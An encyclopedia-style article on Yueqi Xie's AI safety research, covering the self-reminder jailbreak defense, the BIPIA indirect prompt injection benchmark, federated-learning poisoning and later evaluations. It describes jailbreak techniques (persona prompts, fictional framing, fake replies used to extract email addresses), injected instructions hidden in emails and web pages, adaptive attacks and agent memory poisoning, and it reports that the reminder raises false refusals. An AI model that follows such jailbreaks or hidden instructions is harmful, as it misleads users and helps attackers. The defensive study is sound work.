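# Yueqi Xie's work on self-reminder defenses and jailbreak detection

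## Yueqi Xie's career, her stated views and the attacks she studied

Yueqi Xie is a computer scientist who studies the safety of AI chatbots and, more recently, the effects of AI on society. Her work on chatbot safety consists mainly of three papers about large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The first, from 2023, proposed the self-reminder, a short text placed before and after a user's question that reminds the model to answer responsibly. The second introduced BIPIA, a test of whether models obey instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or a web page. The third, from 2024, described GradSafe, which uses a model's internal calculations to detect dangerous prompts. The experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which are now several generations old, so the scores reflect models of that period.

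### Career

Xie earned a bachelor's degree in intelligence science and technology at Peking University in 2020. That year she began a doctorate in computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), advised by Qifeng Chen and Sunghun Kim. Her website lists three stays elsewhere during the doctorate: an internship at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing from March to August 2022, a remote visit to Duke University from March 2023 to February 2024, and a visit to the sociologists at Princeton from April 2024 to March 2025. She worked with Xing Xie and Fangzhao Wu of Microsoft Research Asia on the self-reminder and BIPIA, and with Neil Gong, a security researcher at Duke, on GradSafe. After finishing the doctorate in 2025, she became a postdoctoral research associate at Princeton with the sociologist Yu Xie, her most recent post on record.

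### Chatbots and their attackers in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following spring it had many millions of users, and Microsoft had begun to build it into its Bing search engine and Office software. Developers trained such chatbots in two stages. First, the model learned to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which left it able to continue almost any text, including a guide to committing a crime. Safety training then taught it to refuse harmful requests, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer adjusted the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted score. This training produces a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so a request unlike the ones in training may still get through.

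Companies that build a service on a model usually add a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see. An online shop, for instance, might tell the model to discuss only the shop's products. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any attached documents as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but only training makes the model give one part more authority than another, and that training is imperfect. Both attacks that Xie studied exploit this weakness.

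A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a request for a blackmail letter to the mother of a kidnapped child. ChatGPT refused the plain request but wrote the letter when a jailbreak told it to play a different model with no moral restrictions. Such attacks took no technical skill, since anyone could copy one of the 76 jailbreaks on a public website called Jailbreak Chat. Of the 58 that the group kept for its tests, 57 gave ChatGPT a persona exempt from the usual rules, and 16 also put the persona in a fictional scenario. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had already warned that criminals could use jailbreaks for fraud, terrorism and cybercrime.

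Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for a user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the day's email. The application fetches the messages and adds them to the model's prompt as external content, the term for third-party material included in this way. One message contains an instruction telling the model to add a link to a fraudulent website. If the model follows the instruction, the link appears in a summary that the user has good reason to trust.

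In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the people at risk are mostly outsiders, such as whoever receives the blackmail letter, though the operator may also be embarrassed. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone who never opens the chatbot, and the user is usually the victim. A model should refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is harmful. An injected instruction may look harmless, such as a request to add a link to a summary, but it is wrong because it came from someone with no right to instruct the model. The model should ignore it and finish the summary. A model that learned to refuse every harmful request could therefore still be open to injection.

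The self-reminder paper discusses prompt injection only briefly, in a review of earlier research. Xie and colleagues noted that others had studied prompt injection against applications built on GPT-3, an older model, and reported that ChatGPT could fend off those "relatively simple prompts". Before the end of 2023, however, Xie and Jingwei Yi, her joint first author on the self-reminder paper, had devoted BIPIA entirely to indirect injection.

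### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Most results in this field are attack success rates, the share of attack attempts that produce the response the attacker wanted. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Xie and colleagues counted one jailbreak prompt joined to one harmful request, and their 58 prompts and 10 requests gave 580 combinations. They had first excluded every prompt that worked 20% of the time or less against an undefended ChatGPT. This is sensible in a test of defenses, but it means the success rate without a defense describes jailbreaks selected because they worked. It does not give the chance that an arbitrary jailbreak from the internet would succeed.

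How success is defined matters just as much. In one experiment, the group tried to make ChatGPT reveal people's email addresses. For one set of addresses, the strongest attack extracted an address from the undefended model in 93.2% of attempts, but the address was correct in only 56.0%. Either number could be reported as the success rate, but the second better reflects the actual loss of privacy.

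An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. Researchers care about such attacks because a defense can do very well against jailbreaks written before it existed and then fail once someone studies it. Xie and colleagues wrote two adaptive attacks against their own method. Both surrounded the jailbreak with text telling ChatGPT to disregard any instructions outside it. Testing one's own defense this way is good practice, but two handwritten attempts are a light test, since an attacker can use a computer to generate thousands of variations and keep whichever ones work.

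Methods also differ in how much access they need. Black-box methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods need its internal parameters, the numbers set during training. A company that rents a model over the internet has only black-box access, while anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama-2 can also inspect its parameters. The self-reminder is a black-box method because it only adds text to the input. GradSafe is a white-box method, and BIPIA came with defenses of both kinds. A white-box attacker can use the parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help, while a black-box attacker has to learn from the model's answers.

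### Her stated views

Xie described her aims most directly in *Measuring and Modulating the Social Impact of AI*, a statement for Rising Stars, a program hosted at MIT in 2025 for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. She divides her research in two. In one half, she examines AI models for failures of safety, security and fairness, and looks for practical remedies. In the other, she uses surveys and experiments to find out what people know about AI, what they think of it and how they use it in content creation, the labor market and education. She considers the first half fundamental: "Ensuring the responsibility of AI models is fundamental to shaping their societal outcomes." But she holds that the consequences also depend on how people perceive and use the models, which nobody can learn by testing a model alone. She hopes the evidence will inform policymaking,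 but doesn't name a policy she favors.

The self-reminder paper contains an earlier and sharper statement, though one made jointly by eight authors. Xie and colleagues hoped that researchers would make safety a priority instead of pursuing better performance alone, because they thought the harm to society could otherwise be "potentially disastrous". They were concerned about crimes that people might commit with a chatbot's help, including fraud, terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children. They also thought that a model's existing abilities could help defend it, which would spare developers some expensive retraining. They said that how such models reason, with or without a reminder, was still an open question. Xie and colleagues used only jailbreak prompts that were already public, to avoid circulating new ones.

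Yueqi Xie again criticizes the use of average performance to measure AI in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025), an essay written with Yu Xie. They argue that AI output varies less than the real world does, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this because they mostly ask how good the output is on average. They attribute the loss of variety to models' limited capacity and to the goal of accurate prediction.

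A textbook case illustrates the second cause. Suppose a model has to guess people's incomes from their years of schooling and is scored on the squared error of each guess. The best guess for each level of schooling is the average income at that level, so the guesses leave out all the differences among people with the same schooling. In symbols, Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)], where Y is income and X is schooling, and the guesses keep only the first term on the right. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, which preserves some of the spread, so the size of the effect in ordinary use has to be measured. The two authors consider what the loss could mean for individuals, groups and whole societies, and propose remedies for both AI companies and users. The later journal version, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar*, calls the danger "content homogenization".

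Her views are on record only in her papers and the Rising Stars statement. These sources give no basis for attributing to her a position on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation, or how soon far more capable systems will arrive.

### Other work

Part of Xie's security research concerns federated learning rather than chatbots. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant improves it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines them and starts another round. Hospitals, for example, could train a diagnostic model together without sharing their patients' records. This method is vulnerable because the server has to accept changes from participants it cannot inspect. In a poisoning attack, an attacker controls some of the participants and uses them to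 send back changes that damage the shared model.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that earlier poisoning attacks pushed the model in different directions from round to round, so much of the damage canceled out. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the direction consistent. This can matter a lot, because ten equal steps in one direction cover ten steps' distance, while ten in random directions typically cover about three. PoisonedFL raised the shared model's error rate substantially even when the attacker could not see the honest participants' data or models and did not know which defense the server was using. The last condition makes the result more worrying, because an attack that needs no knowledge of the defense is easier to carry out than an adaptive one. The same three researchers also presented a defense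 at a 2024 machine learning conference. It tries to reconstruct each participant's changes and uses the reconstruction error to detect poisoning.

Xie also worked with Renjie Pi, Tianyang Han and colleagues on MLLM-Protector (2024), a system that aims to make models that read both images and text safe without making them less capable. She was one of the corresponding authors on *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models across different languages* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which examined how models learn facts that were not in their original training. The researchers supplied these facts either in the prompt or through further training. Languages with little written material to train on did worse on all four measures: how effectively the model learned, how well knowledge carried over between languages, which language took priority, and how robust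 the learning was. Earlier research had mostly compared what models already knew in each language. This finding suggests that the gap could persist as developers update their models, because the updates work less well for languages that are already behind.

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how much of a text is the person's when a person gives instructions and a model writes it. They use information theory, which measures information by how surprising something is. If a text y has probability p(y), its self-information is −log p(y). Knowing the person's input x makes the text less surprising, and the size of that drop, log p(y|x) − log p(y), is the information that input and text share. Dividing the drop by the text's self-information gives the human share. If a story carries 1,000 bits of information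 on its own and 600 bits once the instructions are known, the instructions account for 400 bits and the human share is 40%. A poem written from a bare request would score close to zero, while a detailed draft that the model only polished would score high. The ratio does not measure quality, so a dull but very specific instruction can score higher than a brilliant but brief one. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, where Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that the measure distinguished different degrees of human contribution in several creative fields. They also extend it to texts whose human input is unknown, to estimate the minimum a person must have contributed.

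## The 2023 self-reminder defense and how it has held up

*Nature Machine Intelligence* received the self-reminder paper in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and published it that December. In their contribution statement, Xie and colleagues credit the idea to Xie and Fangzhao Wu, and the programming and experiments to Jiawei Shao and Jingwei Yi, who shares first authorship with Xie.

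### How the reminder works

The original self-reminder tells the model before the user's query that it "should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content" and asks for a responsible answer. It repeats the instruction after the query. The model needs no retraining.

Xie and colleagues based the self-reminder defense partly on psychology. People who set themselves cues find it easier to remember a task or control their behavior, and the researchers thought a similar cue might work on a model whose reasoning resembles a person's in some respects. The analogy is loose, and their experiments do not test it.

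Their other main reason came from the jailbreaks themselves. Almost all of these prompts gave ChatGPT a persona, which the group said put the model into a "mode" where its usual rules no longer applied. If a user's text can set the mode, an operator's text should be able to as well. The operator also has the advantage of writing the text that surrounds the user's prompt, so the jailbreak's persona appears in a conversation already framed as one with a responsible assistant. The reminder relies on the same instruction-following training that jailbreaks exploit.

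The group also examined what made some jailbreaks stronger than others. Longer prompts generally succeeded more often, as did prompts that added a fictional scenario or forbade ethical disclaimers. A threatening tone, which 26 of the 58 prompts used, made little or no difference. Prompts with a persona also did better, but only one prompt lacked a persona, so that comparison is very weak evidence.

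### The experiment

Five of the 10 harmful requests in the test set were for misinformation, such as a text on the benefits of eating glass, and the other five were for overtly harmful material, such as a phishing email. The group ran all 580 combinations of jailbreak and request five times, with and without the reminder, which produced too many answers to review by hand.

Two automatic checks judged most of the answers. For the first, the researchers added a request to begin the answer with a particular word, so the word's appearance suggested that the model had complied. For the second, they gave ChatGPT the answer and asked whether it contained the harmful material. People judged the cases where the checks disagreed. In *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"*, which accompanied an earlier draft, Xie, Yi and colleagues compared the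 checks with 200 hand-labeled answers from each condition. The checks agreed about 90% of the time, and when they agreed, they were right over 98% of the time.

The added word may have made the defense look slightly more effective than it was. In a sample of prompts without the word, the reminder cut the attack success rate from 65.74% to 22.04%. With the word, the rate fell from 68.89% to 19.63%. The group considered the difference too small to affect its conclusions.

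### Results on four models

| Model | Attack success without reminder | Attack success with reminder | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The results varied little between runs, so chance does not explain the improvement. But every run used the same 580 prompts, so this consistency does not show that the defense works against new jailbreaks. The attack success rates without the defense also do not rank the four models fairly, because the group had selected the jailbreaks for their success against GPT-3.5.

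Vicuna's developers tuned the open model Llama for conversation without much emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues think Vicuna gained least because a reminder can only strengthen behavior that a model has already learned, which would mean that the self-reminder can supplement safety training but not replace it. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from four models that differ in many other ways, but later tests also suggest it.

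Requests for misinformation were harder to stop than overtly harmful ones. With the reminder in place, GPT-3.5 still complied in about 24% of the misinformation cases, against 14% of the others. GPT-4 complied in about 9% of the misinformation cases and none of the others. The group suggested that developers had focused on more obvious harms during safety training, and that words such as "blackmail" make a bad request easy to recognize. A request for a false news story is harder to recognize because it can look much like a request for a true one.

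The jailbreaks that were hardest to stop with the reminder gave very detailed instructions for a specific goal, or told the model not to mention that it was a responsible AI. The second kind works directly against the reminder, even though the people who wrote those jailbreaks had never seen it.

The reminder worked least well in the experiment on email addresses from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. Against a simple jailbreak, it reduced the share of attempts that produced an Enron address from 62.6% to 21.0%. A multi-step attack set up a jailbreak, added a fake reply in which ChatGPT seemed to accept its new role, and then asked for the address. Against this attack, the reminder reduced the share only from 93.2% to 80.0%, and the share of correct addresses from 56.0% to 46.4%, so an operator could not rely on it to protect personal data. Xie and colleagues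 suspected that the fake reply weakened the reminder.

### Costs for ordinary users

To check whether the reminder made ChatGPT less useful, the group ran twelve standard language tests, including summarization and translation. Scores changed by less than two points on ten of them and rose by nearly three on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The largest loss was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%, apparently because the reminder made the model more cautious and more inclined to answer "neither".

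These tests contain few harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse, so they provide little evidence about false refusals. In one of the supplement's examples, the defended ChatGPT explained the legal procedure for buying a gun in California, but it opened with a statement about its duty to promote responsible behavior and ended with a safety warning. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that such "uninformative" assertions could annoy users, but they did not measure how often the reminder caused false refusals. Later researchers found that it substantially increased them on at least one model.

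### Variations on the reminder

The reminder worked better with text both before and after the query than with either part alone. The text before the query helped more than the text after it, perhaps because prompts in a model's training data often state the model's role at the beginning. The group also tried reminders that warned or praised the model. All of them reduced successful attacks, and praise did slightly better than the rest.

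Xie and colleagues then had AI models write the reminder. ChatGPT produced five versions, all of which lowered the attacks' success rate. GPT-4 next revised these versions and the handwritten one, using a separate practice set of 370 attack prompts. In each round, it reviewed five attacks that had succeeded despite the current reminder, proposed reasons for the failure and rewrote the text. The process ended after ten rounds or once fewer than 5% of the practice attacks succeeded. The best resulting reminder outperformed the handwritten one on the original test set. It included an explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests, which the handwritten one lacked.

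The group's two adaptive attacks did not defeat the self-reminder. One was more effective than the other, although they meant nearly the same thing, so an attack's exact wording matters.

### From handwritten to calculated defenses

In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) also protected a model by adding text to its prompt, but they chose the text by calculation. They counted the self-reminder among earlier defenses that relied too heavily on human judgment. They credited their own approach to adversarial training, an older technique in which developers train a model on attacks against it.

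Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) searches for a defense string of 15 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to place before the user's message. The search alternates between improving a 20-token attack string, to make the model more likely to agree to harmful requests, and improving the defense string, to make it more likely to refuse them. The defense string must also preserve normal answers to harmless questions.

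The program measures progress with a loss, L(x, y) = −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss is small when the desired answer is likely. The defense string is the one that minimizes

α L(harmless question, helpful answer) + (1 − α) L(attack, refusal),

where α sets the balance between usefulness and safety. The search requires a model's internal parameters, but a string found on an open model can also protect models whose parameters are secret. The finished string looks like gibberish.

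Mo and colleagues compared PAT with the self-reminder on five types of attack, most of them automated. The table gives average attack success rates, followed in parentheses by scores on MT-bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability.

| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8% (6.55) | 70.8% (6.58) | 1.8% (6.68) |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% (6.75) | 1.4% (6.60) | 0.8% (6.78) |
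| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% (8.39) | 6.4% (5.57) | 2.6% (8.06) |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% (9.32) | 4.2% (6.28) | 0.8% (8.77) |

The self-reminder performed nearly as well as PAT on Llama-2 but did not protect Vicuna. That contrast supports Xie and colleagues' explanation, though the Vicuna result looks suspicious because the success rates of all five attacks were identical with and without the reminder, even though the defense changes every prompt.

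GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about three points lower on MT-bench with the reminder, which is a more serious finding against it. The original experiments found almost no loss of ability, but they mostly used short tasks with one expected answer. MT-bench uses open questions over several turns, where preachy or evasive answers can lower the score more. This difference in tasks does not explain why Llama-2 and Vicuna lost almost nothing. The result also comes from Mo and colleagues, who were testing the reminder as a competitor to their own method.

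They also attacked PAT with full knowledge of the defense and the model. On Vicuna, one automated attack's success rate rose from 1% to 23%, and another's rose from 5% to 37%. PAT still helped, since the same attacks succeeded 92% and 72% of the time without it. But the increase shows how much less effective a defense can become once attackers optimize against it, and the two handwritten attacks used on the self-reminder were a much weaker test.

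### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

The self-reminder has since become a common baseline, a simple method to compare new ones against. *DoubtProbe* (2026) includes both the handwritten reminder and the version optimized by GPT-4. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a November paper on models that generate text differently from ChatGPT, keeps the original wording, which tells those models to be "a responsible ChatGPT". In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), however, "Self-Reminder" refers to a different procedure, in which the model repeatedly reviews its past answers and writes itself new safety rules, so those scores are not evidence about Xie's method.

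Numbers from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers judge success differently. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects 29 defenses, including the self-reminder, and 19 methods for judging an attack. For one type of attack on an undefended Vicuna, the measured success rate was 29% with one method and above 95% with several others. Comparisons within a single study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

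In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five defenses against 13 attacks on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured the share of otherwise successful attacks that each defense prevented. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the self-reminder prevented 91% on Llama but only 31% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Mistral's weaker safety training, the same explanation Xie's group had given for Vicuna.

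On Llama, the reminder almost matched the strongest defense in the study, a detector that examines the model's internal state and averaged 92%. On Mistral, the detector still prevented 88%. The reminder added about a second of delay and had little effect on accuracy in math and logic. Its lowest result on Llama was 62%, against an attack that works toward its goal gradually over several messages. The 2023 test set did not include attacks of this kind, since each of its attacks was a single prompt.

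In another paper titled *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defenses in September 2026 and counted both successful attacks and false refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the self-reminder reduced the average success rate of nine kinds of jailbreak from 34% to 6.44%, but raised false refusals on 250 harmless questions from 8% to 22%. Partial refusals counted too, so some of these answers may have been hedged rather than useless. Another defense, SafeProbing, which checks for signs of danger while the model is writing, did better on both measures, with 5.11% of jailbreaks succeeding and false refusals on 6.4% of harmless questions.

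The reminder did much better on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model. False refusals rose only from 2.4% to 4.8%, and answers to harmless questions were rated more useful than the undefended model's. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests fell from 3.67% to 1.01%. Mia and colleagues ranked the self-reminder first overall on this model. That ranking depends partly on token count, and the reminder's count is identical to another defense's, which suggests an error. But the reminder also came first when they considered only security and usefulness.

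Both studies used small open models, so it is unclear how much a reminder would help the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. Mia and colleagues extended the tests to agents, which are AI systems that plan a task, use tools and store information for later steps. When an attack planted harmful material in an agent's memory, the self-reminder cut the share of harmful final answers from 17.31% to 5.77%, but about 93% of the stored memories remained unsafe. Against an attack on the agent's planning, the share of harmful answers stayed at 11.54%, and unsafe plans fell only from 91.49% to 89.36%. The percentages are consistent with just 52 tasks per test, so small differences mean little. The unsafe plans and memories still matter because an agent can do damage with a tool before it writes its final answer.

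## BIPIA: testing and defending against instructions hidden in external content

A reminder to refuse harmful requests offers little protection against an injected instruction that looks harmless. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed several defenses and introduced BIPIA, which they describe as the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In their opening example, an instruction hidden in a web page leads GPT-4 to promote fake antivirus software. Jingwei Yi and Yueqi Xie contributed equally to the paper. The group posted it in December 2023 and published it in 2025 at KDD, a leading data mining conference.

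### Building the benchmark

BIPIA's prompts imitate five common uses of a chatbot: answering questions about an email, a web page or a table, summarizing an article, and fixing Python code with help from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The researchers inserted a malicious instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the external content.

They wrote 250 of these instructions, five for each of 50 types of attack. Thirty types target the text tasks. Some assign an unrelated task, some spoil the answer (for instance, by turning it into emoji), and others serve a specific harmful goal such as fraud or propaganda. The remaining 20 types are meant to put malicious code into the model's answer, either to spy on the user's computer or damage it. Half of the types are for training defenses and half for testing them, so a defense cannot succeed just by memorizing the test attacks.

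The test set contains every combination of document, instruction and position. For email, 50 messages, 75 instructions and 3 positions make 11,250 prompts. Web pages, tables and summaries have 100 documents each, which makes 22,500 prompts each, while code has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500. All 86,250 prompts are built from 400 documents and 125 instructions, so the set is less varied than it sounds. Code attacks, which could do the most damage, make up less than 9% of the total, so a model's overall score depends little on them.

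### Results on 25 models

All 25 models followed some of the injected instructions. The attack success rate averaged 11.8%. It was highest for GPT-4, at 31.0%, followed by GPT-3.5, at 26.2%. ChatGLM-6B, a small and much weaker model, had the lowest rate, at 5.3%.

On the text tasks, more capable models were generally more vulnerable. Yi and colleagues measured capability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation between rating and attack success was 0.66, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ratings therefore account for about 44% of the variation in attack success among the models. WizardLM-70B was an exception to the trend, with the third-highest rating but an attack success rate of only 8.0%.

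The group suggested that stronger models are better at understanding and carrying out instructions, including an attacker's. If so, a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is secure. A weak model may try to obey an instruction to encode its answer, fail, and count as having resisted the attack.

The correlation was about zero for code. GPT-4 recognized some of the malicious code as dangerous, especially code meant to damage a computer. This may have offset its greater skill at following instructions.

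Attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time on average when the task was summarization, but only 6% to 8% when it was answering questions about emails, web pages or tables. The group thought the layout of the prompts might be responsible, because the user's question came last in the three question-answering tasks, while nothing followed the article in the summarization prompt. Attacks also worked better when they were compatible with the user's request. A model can answer a question and add an advertisement, but it can't both answer the question and follow an instruction to do something else entirely.

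### Two proposed causes and the defenses built on them

Yi and colleagues conjectured that injections succeed because models cannot reliably tell information from instructions and have not learned to ignore instructions in external content. These are separate failures, since a model might correctly identify a command in an email as external and still follow it.

Each defense therefore combines an explicit reminder not to carry out instructions found in the external content with a marked boundary between that content and the user's request. The reminder resembles the self-reminder, but it concerns where an instruction came from rather than whether it is harmful. The group marked the boundary in three ways.

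The simplest defense puts the external content in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in the latest one, because models are sensitive to what the user said most recently. Another adds worked examples to the prompt. Each example contains external content with an injected instruction, followed by a good answer that ignores the instruction. The real task follows the examples. Both are black-box methods.

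The white-box version changes the model itself. The researchers first added two special tokens to its vocabulary to mark the start and end of external content. They then paired each training prompt that contained an attack with an answer unaffected by the attack. These answers came from the original datasets, or from the same model or GPT-4 when given the prompt without the attack. Finally, they trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, to make the unaffected answer more likely even with the attack still in the prompt. As in Prompt Adversarial Tuning, the loss is −log p(answer | prompt), here summed over all the training answers.

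### How well the defenses worked

The table gives overall attack success rates. The group could not fine-tune GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, whose parameters are secret.

| Model | No defense | Worked examples | Separate turns | Fine-tuning on GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.0% | 24.1% | 20.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.2% | 18.8% | 18.4% | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.3% | 16.6% | 10.2% | 0.5% |

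The paper's abstract overstates the black-box defenses by calling them "highly effective". With separate turns, a fifth of the attacks on GPT-4 still succeeded. The benefit also varied widely by task. The attack success rate fell from 28.6% to 1.0% on code, but only from 27.9% to 25.9% on questions about web pages. The paper's conclusion that these methods cannot make models robust is closer to the evidence.

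Yi and colleagues also write that all the black-box defenses substantially reduced attack success, but worked examples slightly raised the overall attack success rate for Vicuna-13B. A difference of one or two points may not mean much, because the undefended model scored 12.9% in the survey of 25 models and 15.3% here. The increase on email questions, from 12.4% to 23.5%, is harder to dismiss.

Fine-tuning was far more effective, but the claim that it does not compromise performance holds only for the smaller model. Vicuna-7B's score on MT-bench, the test of general conversational ability, stayed at about 4.8 after training on GPT-4's answers. Vicuna-13B's score fell from 5.21 to 4.55 with GPT-4's answers and to 1.66 with answers from the original datasets. The group thought the dataset answers made the model rigid and less likely to explain its answers. Training Vicuna-7B on its own answers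 raised the success rate of attacks on the code task from 16.3% to 22.4%.

The researchers removed each of the defense's two parts in turn to compare their effects. Removing the boundary weakened the defense more than removing the reminder did, for both the black-box and white-box methods. For the black-box methods, this suggests that marking where the external content is helps more than warning the model about it. The white-box comparison is less informative because removing the boundary also meant removing the fine-tuning, which was most of the defense.

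The near-zero rates come from tests on fixed attacks that have different goals from the training attacks but resemble them in style. Yi and colleagues reported no attacks optimized against their defenses. They warned developers against relying too heavily on the defenses without testing each complete application, including by having people try to break it.

### Later use of BIPIA and its ideas

Researchers still use BIPIA, mostly to evaluate new defenses. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) screens external content for instructions before the model acts on it. Its detector was trained on texts that do not overlap with BIPIA, so the benchmark is a better test of how well the method generalizes. *MIPIAD* (2026) adapts BIPIA's attacks to evaluate a detector in English and Bangla. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*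 (2026) counts an attack as successful if the injected text influences the answer at all, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2023.

BIPIA tests models that read a document and write an answer, while newer benchmarks test agents, which can also act. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB give agents a range of tools, and WASP plants instructions in live web pages. A successful injection in these settings can make the agent take an action the user never requested, not just give a bad answer. *CoDeL* (2026) credits BIPIA as the first benchmark but notes that BIPIA built its attacks from templates.

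The first half of the conjecture has become a common explanation. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) also attributes injection to models' failure to distinguish instructions from data. But defenses that try to fix this through the prompt alone have done badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defenses similar to BIPIA's black-box methods, one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the external content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. People also found hundreds of successful attacks by hand. These were not BIPIA's exact defenses, but they also depend on the model respecting a boundary described in its prompt.

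According to *PlanGuard* (2026), detectors trained to spot attacks often miss new kinds, and fine-tuning a model to resist attacks is expensive. Checks for text that a model rates as unusually improbable raise too many false alarms on complex but harmless documents.

Some newer defenses don't need to recognize an attack. MELON, which *CoDeL* reviews, runs an agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent takes the same action, the external content probably caused it. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a defense that selects external content for its relevance to the user's question, and reports that it was the only defense tested that remained usable against a fully adaptive attacker.

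### Current models and agents

Attackers now use indirect injection on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The leading developers have adopted something close to BIPIA's white-box approach, but train against much stronger attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and follow the user's original request. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

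Results from 2026 are much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the model succeeded 0.21% of the time in the company's own test, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, so the 0.21% rate may understate how often other attacks would succeed. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

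Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports lower attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The model was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. Anthropic announced newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These results weaken BIPIA's finding that more capable models are more vulnerable. The strongest models of 2023 were the easiest to hijack, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are more capable and more resistant than their predecessors. The old pattern may still hold weakly among models from the same generation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for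 Luna.

The Gray Swan scores still come from a fixed collection of attacks, which the company selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse against attacks tailored to them. The scores also depend on which attacks are included. The Decoder gives the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts as 2.0%, but the later Fable 5.1 report, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, puts it at 4.8%.

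Persistence also helps an attacker. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a screen without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the lower figure suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

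Adaptive attackers with large budgets can still defeat current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

Developers have therefore added checks outside the model. Anthropic scans the output of an agent's tools for injected instructions, and a separate classifier can block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Google (2025) removes suspicious URLs and asks users to confirm some actions.

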